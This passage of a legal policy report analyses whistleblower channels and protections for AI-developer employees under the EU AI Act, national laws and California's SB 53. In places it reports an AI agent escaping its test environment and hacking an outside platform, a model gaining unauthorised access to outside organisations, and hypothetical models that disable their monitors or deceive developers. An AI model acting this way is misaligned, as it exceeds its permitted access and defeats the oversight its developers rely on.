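| Complaint tool (Article 85) | Any person or organisation | No | AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence |
| Downstream channel (Article 89(2)) | Companies that build AI systems on a general-purpose model | No | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 by the model's provider |

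With some exceptions, the AI Office has exclusive competence over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's chatbot, and over systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* mentions YouTube, TikTok and Google Search among these.

A customer who thinks that a developer's chatbot breaks the AI Act can use the complaint tool, but not to report a badly protected server, because the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of model providers.

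Companies that build on a model can complain that its provider has breached those duties. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires a company to explain why it qualifies, give reasons for its complaint and email a signed form. PPC Land found that the Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the file, and that the accused provider can consult the file to defend itself. A start-up that depends on a developer's model may well hesitate to accuse its supplier under these conditions.

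An independent security researcher who comes across the server seems unable to use any of the three channels. He has no professional connection to the developer and does not build on its model, and the complaint tool excludes the subject. He can still write to the AI Office, but no procedure guarantees him a reply.

### The AI Office or a national authority?

Koivula and Koch wrote in 2025, before the tool existed, that whistleblowers would probably be best protected if they reported to a national authority, which could pass the case on to an EU body. Article 6(4) of the Directive weakens that advice, because it protects people who report to EU bodies "under the same conditions as persons who report externally".

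The AI Office does not provide this protection itself. If the developer dismisses her, she must go to a French court. Before August 2026, people who used the tool had to rely mainly on confidentiality.

Reporting to a national authority still has some advantages. National authorities are legally bound by deadlines and confidentiality rules, whereas the AI Office's are its own commitments. Article 20 of the Directive also entitles whistleblowers to help from national authorities against retaliation. In some countries this can include a certificate that the person qualifies for protection, which could help in court.

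However, a national authority can do little about the server itself, because the AI Office enforces the duties of model providers. The authority would have to forward the report to the AI Office, so more people would learn of it and the investigation would start later. Some countries may not have had a suitable authority. Koivula and Koch found that the Irish government had not yet designated a body to receive disclosures about AI.

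The AI Office therefore seems the better place to report a breach of Article 55. The engineer can still ask a national authority or a lawyer about her position beforehand. A national authority is the more natural choice if her concern is mainly about something else, such as misuse of personal data.

### What the AI Office can do with a report

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to compel a company to respond. It would probably start by requesting the developer's security records. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that refusing such a request can lead to a fine even if the server turns out to be secure. The office can also evaluate a model itself and restrict its availability in the EU. It is very unlikely to take a model off the market over one server that the company could fix in a week, but the possibility gives the company a reason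 to fix it.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion, and one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

The AI Office began to use its powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

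Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relies on Euronews reporting, links these requests to two incidents from the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office reportedly wrote to the companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

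No whistleblower is known to have prompted the requests, but the episode suggests how one could help. A regulator that receives an incomplete set of documents cannot easily tell what is missing. An employee could inform the office, for example, that a second incident report exists and give its title and who has a copy, so that the office can ask for it by name.

How far the office can go after that is less certain. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the two incidents. The OpenAI agent escaped during testing, and whether the Act applies to models before release is debatable. No fine appears to have followed by early December. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups have urged EU leaders to back full enforcement.

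### Staff and missing figures

According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the enforcement powers took effect. These staff have to assess models from some of the world's richest companies, whose own safety teams have better access to the models and far more computing power.

The AI Office's three staff may be enough to receive the reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and had perhaps 30 to 50 people to sift them, or roughly 500 to 830 tips each. The AI Office's staff would have to receive at least 1,500 reports a year to be as busy, which would be surprising from an industry with so few large developers. Checking whether a report is right is harder. A specialist might need a few days to check a server's settings, but checking a claim that a model can help someone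 make a biological weapon could occupy a team for months.

A year after the tool opened, the number of reports it has received does not appear to be public. It is also not known how many fell within the AI Office's competence, how often the office met its deadlines, or whether any report led to a request for information. The Commission has good reason to be cautious, because if it announced that it had received two reports about a company, the company might work out who had sent them. But it could publish one annual total for all companies without exposing anyone.

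### Thirty earlier whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, published by Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker in March 2026, offers a way to test the tool's design. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers by Government Accountability Project and on Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on most cases, using interviews and press reports to look for 58 pieces of information about each. They left items blank where the evidence was unclear, so many of their results are ranges.

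Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Employers unjustly dismissed 20% to 30%, and at least four people received death threats. At least 87% seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, while at least a third also bore a grudge. At least 43% feared retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported to someone outside it. Many users of the EU tool will probably have complained to their employer first, which makes them easier to identify.

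Beri and Baker make ten recommendations. The EU follows some of them much better than others:

| Recommendation | Position in the EU |
|---|---|
| Pay whistleblowers a large share of the penalty | No rewards |
| Set penalties above the gain from breaking the law | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Ban retaliation, and ideally enforce the ban proactively | Banned, but the whistleblower usually has to sue |
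| Offer witness protection after threats of violence | Left to national authorities |
| Accept anonymous reports | Yes |
| Protect identities with good cybersecurity | Encryption and restricted access |
| Provide enough staff and money | Doubtful for evaluating models |
| Publicise the channel, including through mandatory training | Publicity, but no mandatory training |
| Build trust by showing that the channel works | No figures or outcomes published |
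| Advise people who are unsure whether to report | Advice on the process |

The study makes the missing figures more important. If many potential whistleblowers stay silent because they expect nothing to happen, the AI Office could encourage them by describing, without names, a case in which a report led a company to fix a problem. The Directive helps a little with publicity by requiring companies with an internal channel to give staff clear information about reporting to authorities and, where relevant, to EU bodies.

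Advice could be particularly useful in AI, where it is often hard to tell whether a worrying result is a breach. The AI Office will advise people on whether its channel suits their concern. Someone not ready to approach a regulator can use AIWI's Third Opinion service, which finds experts to answer an insider's questions anonymously without requiring confidential information.

The study gives little support for anonymity, the tool's best feature. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought it, and two of those later lost it. Beri and Baker attribute the low number mainly to their sample, because anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous, and to the stress the whistleblowers were under. They also note that going public may be safer in one respect, because everyone can see when the employer retaliates.

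The sample also includes only people who eventually got their report out, so it cannot show how they differ from colleagues who kept quiet. Nearly three-quarters of the cases are American, and none is recent enough to involve today's AI developers. The study is useful for showing what whistleblowers go through, but its percentages poorly predict how many engineers would use the tool.

### Should the EU pay whistleblowers?

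The AI Office does not pay whistleblowers. The SEC pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Beri and Baker want an AI programme to pay at least as much, and perhaps more if the penalties are not very high.

One argument for rewards is that whistleblowers in AI may give up exceptionally high pay and have few other employers to turn to. If the AI Office fined a developer €15 million and paid the whistleblower 10%, she would receive €1.5 million, close to the value of the equity Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to give up when he left OpenAI.

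The evidence that financial rewards encourage whistleblowing comes mostly from outside Beri and Baker's 30 cases. They cite a review of experiments which found that rewards make people more likely to report, and they point to the SEC's record. Financial motives of some kind played a part in eight of their cases, although only four whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. The SEC's success suggests that rewards help, but its programme also offers anonymity and a powerful regulator, so rewards alone do not explain that success.

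One objection is that rewards attract false reports. Beri and Baker reply that false reports do little harm as long as the regulator rejects them. Companies would have less reason to obey the law if the regulator often punished innocent ones. Rejecting false reports requires enough competent staff, and a large number of speculative claims would burden an office with 36 evaluators. In the year the SEC received almost 25,000 tips, it gave awards to only 47 people.

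Money might also weaken the moral motives that drive most whistleblowers. An engineer who would have reported the server out of duty may dislike being seen as doing it for the money, and her colleagues may trust her less. Beri and Baker found conflicting experimental evidence on this but still concluded that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

They accept that some people, such as auditors, should perhaps receive less because they already have a reason to find wrongdoing. The same argument could apply to a developer's safety testers. But testers are also among the people most likely to know of a serious breach, so excluding them would make the programme much weaker.

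Paying whistleblowers a share of the fine can also reward them for waiting. If the AI Office persuades the developer to secure the server within a week and imposes no fine, the engineer has prevented a theft but earns nothing. If she waits until someone steals the weights, the fine and her reward may both be larger. The EU could avoid this by paying fixed amounts for useful information, although the office would then have to decide what each report was worth.

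An engineer in Paris would probably benefit more from better enforcement of the ban on retaliation than from a small chance of a large payment. Rewards would make the biggest difference to people outside the EU, whom the Directive generally does not protect. The SEC already pays foreigners, and bills in the US Congress would create similar rewards for tips about illegal exports of AI chips, including tips from non-citizens, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026). The EU could pay a Californian engineer for information that leads to a fine in Europe, even though it cannot stop a Californian company from dismissing her.

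## Whistleblower protection for AI Act breaches from 2 August 2026

The AI Office cannot stop a developer from dismissing the person who reported it, so whistleblowers in the EU depend on the Whistleblower Directive and national law for protection. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act, but its effect in a member state may depend on whether that state has updated its own law.

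### What Article 87 adds

Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of people who report them. According to recital 172, the Directive should apply because people who report infringements of the Act should have protection under EU law. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces both the article and the recital in its online guide, *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*.

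Article 87 applies the whole Directive to reports of AI Act breaches. A company's internal channel must now handle these reports, and a whistleblower who loses her job can rely on the reversed burden of proof. The article covers the entire Act, including the duties of model providers, the list of banned AI practices and the rules for companies that only use AI systems.

Article 87 of the AI Act mentions "reporting" but not public disclosure, which the Directive treats as a separate route. A company might therefore argue that an engineer who told a newspaper about an AI Act breach has no protection, even if she met the conditions in Article 15 of the Directive. The argument is weak because the Directive defines a reporting person to include someone who discloses information publicly.

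Article 87 also refers to "infringements", while the Directive uses "breaches", a term that includes acts that defeat a rule's purpose. This wider meaning should apply to the AI Act too, since the whole Directive applies, including its definitions.

### Why it took effect only in August 2026

The AI Act applies generally from 2 August 2026, with exceptions listed in Article 113. The first bans on AI practices applied from 2 February 2025, and the duties of general-purpose model providers from 2 August 2025. Prighter's *Post-market monitoring, information sharing and market surveillance* shows Article 87 in a section on remedies within the chapter on market surveillance. The article is not among the exceptions, so it took effect on 2 August 2026.

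The EU could have set an earlier date for whistleblower protection. Under Article 113, only Article 78 from the same chapter applies from August 2025. It requires authorities to keep companies' information confidential, so the Act covered developers' trade secrets a year before it covered employees who report developers' breaches.

The Act gives no reason for the delay. Model providers already owed the duties before August 2026, and an employee who reported a breach could lose her job. One defence of the delay is that the AI Office could not fine providers before then either, so an earlier report would have achieved less, but the employee's risk of dismissal did not depend on the AI Office's power to fine.

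The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), did not change the AI Act's general application date of 2 August 2026. None of its 43 numbered changes to the Act alters Articles 53, 55 or 87. It does rewrite some of the exceptions in Article 113, which moves most rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028.

The postponement still affects some whistleblowers. Suppose an employee finds that her company trained a system for sorting job applications on badly biased data. Article 87 applies to her report, but the main duties she would accuse the company of breaching do not apply until December 2027. She could report a breach that is very likely to happen, though the company could reply that it still has time to fix the system.

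### Reports made before that date

For a year, model providers had duties under the AI Act while employees had no express protection for reporting breaches. Koivula and Koch argued in 2025 that some employees might be protected anyway, because the Directive already covered product safety, consumer protection, personal data and the security of network and information systems.

The strength of this argument depended on the facts. Suppose an engineer reported the badly protected server in December 2025. If the server held users' conversations as well as model weights, her report concerned personal data and the Directive probably covered it. If it held only the weights, she had to show that EU network security rules applied to her employer, or at least that she had good reason to think so. A tester who reported that the company had skipped its tests of whether the model would help with biological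 weapons would have struggled to fit that report into any of these fields. Product safety comes closest, but those rules mainly concern harm to the people who use a product, not to the victims of a user's attack.

Employees could also rely on a reasonable mistake about the law. That became harder in November 2025, when the Commission warned users of its new reporting tool that protection for AI Act reports would not begin until August 2026.

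Article 87 has no transitional rule for cases that began before 2 August 2026 and continued after it. If a company breached Article 55 in May 2026 and an engineer reported it in September, she should be protected, because Article 87 concerns the report and the company already owed the duty in May.

The outcome is less clear if an employee reported in June 2026 and the company dismissed her for it in September. Protection under the Directive depends on what she had reasonable grounds to believe when she reported, and in June the Directive's scope did not yet include the AI Act. She could argue that the ban on retaliation applied by the time she was dismissed. Anyone who reported a problem before 2 August 2026 would be safer reporting it again if it still exists.

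### If national law omits the AI Act

Some national laws protect reports of any breach of EU law. Others list the laws or fields they cover, and a list written before 2024 will not mention the AI Act. If a private developer in a country with such a list dismisses an engineer for reporting a breach of Article 55, whether she has a claim depends on what it means for a regulation to "apply" a directive.

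On a protective reading, an employee who reports a breach of the AI Act can rely on Article 87 against her employer even if national law does not cover her report. Article 87 is part of a regulation, so on this reading it binds companies directly. Under *Marshall*, one private party cannot rely on an untransposed directive against another, but the employee would be relying on a regulation. Recital 172 supports this reading, because a national parliament could otherwise defeat the recital's aim by not legislating.

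On a narrow reading, the Directive only obliges member states to legislate, as directives normally do. Its final article addresses it to the member states, and Article 19 requires them to prohibit retaliation. The Directive also lets them choose the penalties and the responsible authorities. The EU amended the Directive in its regulations on crowdfunding and crypto-assets, but not in the AI Act, although that Act does amend a directive on collective lawsuits by consumers. On this reading, the engineer could only ask the court to interpret national law generously or seek compensation from the state.

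The protective reading seems stronger on the main question. Every member state already has a whistleblower law with remedies and responsible authorities, so a court would only have to disregard an omission from a list, and Article 87 specifies exactly what is missing. The narrow reading is more convincing on fining the employer, because a court should not punish a company under a national law that did not cover its conduct. The engineer might therefore win compensation without the company being penalised.

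Relying on this would be premature until the Court of Justice has ruled. Article 87 has applied for only four months, and a case must first reach a national court that refers the question.

### Germany's amendment

Germany avoided the question four days before it would have arisen. Its 2023 whistleblower law, the Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz, lists the kinds of breaches it covers, which the German parliament's research service describes in *Der persönliche und sachliche Anwendungsbereich der Whistleblower-Richtlinie und des deutschen Hinweisgeberschutzgesetzes* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026). The law covers all criminal offences, as well as lesser offences that carry a fine if the rule in question protects life, health or employees' rights. In certain named fields, it covers every breach of German law or directly applicable EU law. A failure to secure a model's weights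 did not clearly fit any of these categories.

In July 2026 Germany passed the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, which implements the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). Article 2 adds breaches of the AI Act to the list in section 2(1) of Germany's whistleblower law. The implementing law is dated 22 July, appeared in the federal gazette on 28 July and took effect the next day.

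The new item covers a breach even if it carries no fine and endangers no one's health. The main part of the implementation law deals only with AI systems, since the AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models, but the new item covers breaches by those providers too. It therefore protects an engineer in Berlin who reports that a provider of such a model has breached Article 55.

According to the government's bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the amendment was meant to satisfy Article 87 by ensuring that the whistleblower law applies to the reporting and disclosure of AI Act breaches. The government evidently believed it had to change the list, which fits the narrow reading, but a careful government would also correct a misleading list that the courts could ignore. Because the bill's explanation mentions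 disclosure as well as reporting, an engineer in Germany has little reason to worry that Article 87 doesn't mention disclosure.

The amendment came so late because it was part of the law that appointed Germany's supervisory authorities under the AI Act. The Act required member states to appoint these authorities by 2 August 2025, and Germany did so a year later. If parliament had needed another month, an engineer who lost her job in early August would have had to argue about the meaning of Article 87.

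German employees also need to choose the right office. The implementation law makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, the central office for complaints about AI Act breaches. But the whistleblower law protects people who use the channels it provides for, and the federal government's general external channel is at the Federal Office of Justice. An engineer's report to the complaints office may therefore not be protected. Koivula and Koch note that the Federal Office of Justice also advises people on protection before they report.

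Adding the AI Act to the list did not change Germany's rules on proof and remedies, for which Government Accountability Project gave the country the lowest score in the EU.

### Ireland, France and Poland

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have offices in Dublin, so many of their European staff depend on Irish law. The Protected Disclosures Act 2014 covers failure to comply with any legal obligation, except obligations under the worker's own contract. Duties in the AI Act are legal obligations, so an engineer in Dublin hardly needs Article 87 to bring her report within the 2014 Act. The 2014 Act also covers wrongdoing outside Ireland, such as a failure to protect a server in California.

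The Irish Act also covers danger to the health or safety of any individual. It might therefore protect an engineer who believes that a model will help someone build a weapon, even if the developer has broken no rule.

It is less clear which Irish authority should receive the report, because Ireland may not yet have designated a regulator to take disclosures about AI. The Protected Disclosures Commissioner accepts reports, and people can use its pre-engagement procedure to find out whether a disclosure qualifies for protection. The engineer can report a breach by a model provider through the AI Office's tool.

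Koivula and Koch also write that the Directive covers people who work outside the EU under an EU employment contract. If they are right, an engineer hired in Dublin and sent to San Francisco would have protection that a colleague with a Californian contract lacks.

France did not need to amend its law either. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, French law covers any breach of EU law, any attempt to conceal one, and threats or harm to the public interest. An engineer in Paris can report the server as a breach of the AI Act. If she is unsure whether the Act applies to the model, she can describe the danger to the public instead.

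Poland's 2024 law is narrower. It adds two main subjects to the Directive's fields: the finances of the state and local government, and people's constitutional rights in their dealings with the authorities. Neither would cover a private developer's breach of Article 55. Unless Poland has amended the law since the research service wrote in February 2026, an engineer in Warsaw would be protected only if a court accepted the protective reading of Article 87.

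### Which concerns count as breaches

Even where national law covers the AI Act, an employee must link her concern to a duty in the Act. The table gives examples of these duties for general-purpose models.

| What the employee finds | Duty | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| The company's technical file conceals how it trained the model | Documentation for the authorities (Article 53) | All, except open-source models without systemic risk |
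| The published summary of training data leaves out a huge collection of pirated books | Training data summary (Article 53) | All |
| Managers cancel the tests for weaknesses to meet a release date | Model evaluation (Article 55) | Systemic risk only |
| Tests reveal a grave danger and nobody acts on it | Risk assessment and mitigation (Article 55) | Systemic risk only |
| The company hides a failure that contributed to a death | Serious incident reporting (Article 55) | Systemic risk only |
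| The weights are on a badly protected server | Cybersecurity (Article 55) | Systemic risk only |

Poor server security is among the easier breaches to report, because an engineer can photograph the settings and a regulator can check them without predicting what the model might do.

The same server would not put a company in breach of Article 55 if the model on it posed no systemic risk. The engineer may not know how much computing power the company used to train the model. She can still be protected if she had reasonable grounds to think it was above the threshold, for instance because managers had described it internally as the company's most powerful model.

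Developers also sell finished AI systems, such as chatbots and image generators, to which other parts of the Act apply. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A developer breaches this ban, even if it didn't intend anyone to make such images, if the system's design makes them a foreseeable and reproducible result and the safeguards are inadequate. An engineer whose tests show that users can easily get round the filter therefore has a breach to report.

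A company can also break the law by giving the AI Office an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply about an AI system that the Office supervises. The Office can fine the company for this under the Omnibus, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union. An employee who knows that her company left an incident out of its reply can report the omission, even if the incident itself broke no rule.

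The exception for older models will matter less as its end in August 2027 approaches. If an employee learns in June 2027 that her company has done nothing to prepare, she could reasonably report a breach that is very likely to occur. By then, developers will also have replaced many of these older models.

### Models used only inside the company

Suppose a developer uses its newest model only to write code and run experiments. A researcher discovers that the model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it, but managers keep using the model. It is uncertain whether she can report this as a breach of the AI Act.

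Under Article 2, the Act applies to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union" (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The developer has not put this model on any market. It may be a provider because of its other models, but that does not necessarily mean Article 55 covers everything in its laboratory.

The researcher could argue from Recital 97 of the Act, which exempts a provider's own model from the duties only when the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code behind a commercial chatbot could well be essential to that product, but one that a small team uses for an unrelated experiment probably is not. A recital helps to interpret the articles but cannot extend them, so a court might still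 hold that Article 2 excludes both models.

The uncertainty may help the researcher. She needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her information falls within the Directive's scope, and it would be hard to call her belief unreasonable when specialist lawyers disagree about the question. She would lose this advantage if the Court of Justice or clear Commission guidance settled the question against her. Until then, she should explain in her report how the company uses the model in its products.

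### Departures from the Code and company policies

Departing from the Code is not in itself a breach of the AI Act. Recital 41 of the Omnibus describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect", and the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve them through an implementing act, a binding measure that could have given the Code general validity across the EU.

A departure can still be evidence of a breach. Suppose a signatory has agreed to let outside experts evaluate a model and then cancels the evaluation because it would delay the release. The AI Office will want to know how else the company met its legal duty to evaluate the model. If the company has no good answer, it has probably breached Article 55.

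An employee should therefore report a suspected breach of the article and mention the Code in support. If she complains only that the company broke a commitment in the Code, the company could argue that her report was not about EU law. The same applies if she complains only that a developer broke its own safety policy. Polish law partly solves this by letting a company accept internal reports about breaches of its own rules or ethical standards, and the law's protection then covers those reports.

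### Does Article 55 make most dangers reportable?

The right-to-warn signatories complained that whistleblower protection doesn't cover dangers that break no rule. Article 55 addresses much of this complaint for the most capable models, because an employee who can describe a grave danger can usually describe it as a systemic risk that the company had to deal with.

This works well when a company has neglected the danger. For example, a tester may fear that a new model could help somebody make a biological weapon. The company has probably failed to assess a systemic risk if it never looked into the question, and it has failed to mitigate one if its tests confirmed the danger and it released the model without safeguards.

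It works much less well when the company has acted but the tester thinks it did too little. Suppose the company tested the model, added a filter that stops 95% of dangerous requests, and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The tester may be right that a determined attacker would try twenty times. But the Act does not fix an acceptable level of risk, so she is challenging a judgement that the company makes first and the AI Office reviews later. Many serious disagreements at developers with large safety teams will probably be like this.

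She may still be protected if she reasonably believes that the filter is too weak to count as mitigation. Her chances are better if she can show that the filter failed in a particular test than if she only has a general sense that the company is moving too fast. A fear about what models might do in five years is even harder to present as a current failure to mitigate risk.

The breadth of Article 55 also favours employees because a company cannot easily tell in advance which warnings a court would treat as reports of a breach. The safest way for the company to avoid a retaliation claim is to treat every serious warning about systemic risk as protected.

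Article 55 does not apply to smaller models. In countries whose whistleblower laws cover only breaches, an employee who reports a danger from a smaller model may have to rely on freedom of expression. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste recount the leading case, *Heinisch v Germany*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2011. Heinisch worked in a home for the elderly and complained for about 15 months that staff shortages prevented proper care. Her lawyer then filed a criminal complaint for fraud, which prosecutors dropped. After her trade union publicised the matter in a leaflet, her employer dismissed her without notice.

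The European Court of Human Rights held that Heinisch's dismissal violated her freedom of expression. It considered the public interest in the information, whether it was true, what else she could have done and why she acted. An engineer dismissed for disclosing that a model is dangerous could make the same argument without identifying a breach of the AI Act, but she could not know beforehand how judges would weigh these factors. Heinisch won in the first German court, lost on appeal and failed in two higher courts before she succeeded in Strasbourg.

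## United States laws and bills since 2024

The US constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, not private employers, so an engineer dismissed by a private company in California could not win on free speech grounds as Heinisch did in Strasbourg. She would need a statute that protects her. California passed a narrow one for employees of AI developers in 2025, and a broader federal bill has been before Congress since May 2025.

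### Federal law without an AI bill

Congress has protected whistleblowers one sector at a time, and the United States has no general whistleblower law for private employees. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists protections for workers in the nuclear industry in 1978, the federal government in 1989 and later the airlines.

These laws are poorly suited to AI. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers reports of danger, but only by government employees (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Laws for private employees generally cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect people at publicly traded companies with AI products, but only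 if they report something like securities fraud or a breach of SEC rules. The same limit applied to the SEC complaint against OpenAI.

American employees also have fewer breaches to report than their European colleagues. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no federal law aimed specifically at the developers of the most capable models, and no general duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Because federal law has no equivalent of Article 55, an employee who warns about a model often cannot cite a federal rule that the developer has broken.

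Sayidali and colleagues illustrate this with the OpenAI agent that escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the escape and warned a government body.

They also argue that Congress should act before a disaster, since it passed the main financial whistleblower laws only after the collapse of Enron and the 2008 financial crisis. But Congress gave nuclear workers whistleblower protection the year before the accident at Three Mile Island.

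### Whom California's SB 53 protects

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Anthropic endorsed, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The act imposes transparency duties on developers and adds whistleblower protections to the state's Labor Code. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

The act applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. This is ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, including affiliates' revenue.

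The new protections apply only to a "covered employee", defined as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths resulting from the theft of a model's weights, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. A tester who checks whether a model could help build a weapon is covered, but an engineer who trains the same model and notices the danger by chance probably isn't. Freelance testers probably aren't covered either, because the definition does not mention contractors. It also does not mention former employees, whom OpenAI's exit agreements had stopped from speaking out.

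Other employees keep their rights under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, and SB 53 confirms that they can use it to report violations of the act. But SB 53 gives no added protection to an engineer outside the safety team who sees a danger but no violation.

### Which concerns count in California

A covered employee can report either of two things. One is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe in the danger, but the definition of catastrophic risk is demanding:

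- The risk must be foreseeable and material.
- A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of shares does not count.
- In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

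A tester who finds that a model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent easily meets this test. Finding that a chatbot encourages distressed teenagers to harm themselves would not be enough, however many teenagers use it, because the harm would come from many separate conversations.

A high threshold directs the state's attention to the worst dangers and gives companies some idea of which reports the law protects. But the number of victims is often the least certain part of a forecast. A tester may have good evidence that a model can break into a hospital's computers without knowing whether 5 or 500 patients would die. She needs only reasonable cause, so an honest estimate should be enough, but a company's lawyers would have many grounds to dispute it.

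Employees can also report violations of the act's transparency duties, and no minimum number of deaths applies to these reports. Large developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and not make materially false or misleading statements about how they follow it. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

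In California, a large developer breaks the law if it releases a model without following its own published framework. Bommasani and colleagues had used almost exactly this case as an example of risky conduct that whistleblower laws might not cover. The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from models that the company uses only in-house. EU law is unclear on this subject.

### Channels and remedies under SB 53

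The act protects reports to California's Attorney General, to a federal authority, to a manager with authority over the employee, or to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Employees can use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The act does not protect reports to journalists, independent safety organisations or foreign regulators such as the AI Office.

Large developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the whistleblower every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken, whereas the Directive requires only a single reply within three months. At least once a quarter, the company must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. A safety team's warning should therefore reach the board even if the head of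 the team wants to suppress it.

A developer may not use a contract or policy to stop a covered employee from making a protected report. It must also tell these employees about their rights, by a permanent notice at work or a yearly written notice that each of them acknowledges.

If a company retaliates, the employee can sue. She must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against her, which is the ordinary civil standard. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. That standard is higher than the employee's, whereas the Directive sets no special standard for the employer's proof.

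A court can award attorney's fees and order temporary relief once there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. In deciding, it must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. A dismissed tester could therefore get her job back while the case continues, although the company may still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

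The act is weaker on punishment. It allows fines of up to $1 million for breaches of the transparency duties, but not for retaliation. It also sets no amount of compensation, so the employee has to rely on other California law for that.

### Late changes and the first year

In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reported for the San Francisco Public Press that late amendments to California's AI bill had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had sought. According to the California Legislature's official analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the State Assembly amended the bill on 5 September 2025, a little over three weeks before it became law. The analysis lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as sponsors, and describes the result as "enhanced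 whistleblower protections".

Both descriptions are partly true. The act did add rights for safety staff, and the preserved section 1102.5 answers part of the complaint about eligibility. But section 1102.5 does not protect people excluded by the narrow definition if they report a danger that breaks no law. "Illusion" is too strong a word for a law with this burden of proof, but it is accurate enough as a description of an engineer's belief that the act protects everyone at the company.

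Little is known about how employees have used the law in its first year. From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the employee reports the office has reviewed, and no earlier count appears to be public. The Attorney General's figures will not include complaints that stay inside a company or show how many whistleblowers later lost their jobs.

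The law may have influenced companies' own rules. Anthropic's reporting policy and OpenAI's longer one came out within a month of the law taking effect, though AIWI was also campaigning for companies to publish their policies.

### New York and Illinois

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It is unclear whether either framework protects employees. California put its transparency duties and its whistleblower rules in different legal codes, so another state could easily copy the transparency duties without the whistleblower rules.

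According to Sayidali and colleagues, most state whistleblower laws protect only reports of legal violations, and New York is the exception. An employee there may therefore be protected when reporting a danger, regardless of what the state's AI law provides. In Illinois, a law modelled on California's may not include the same protection.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

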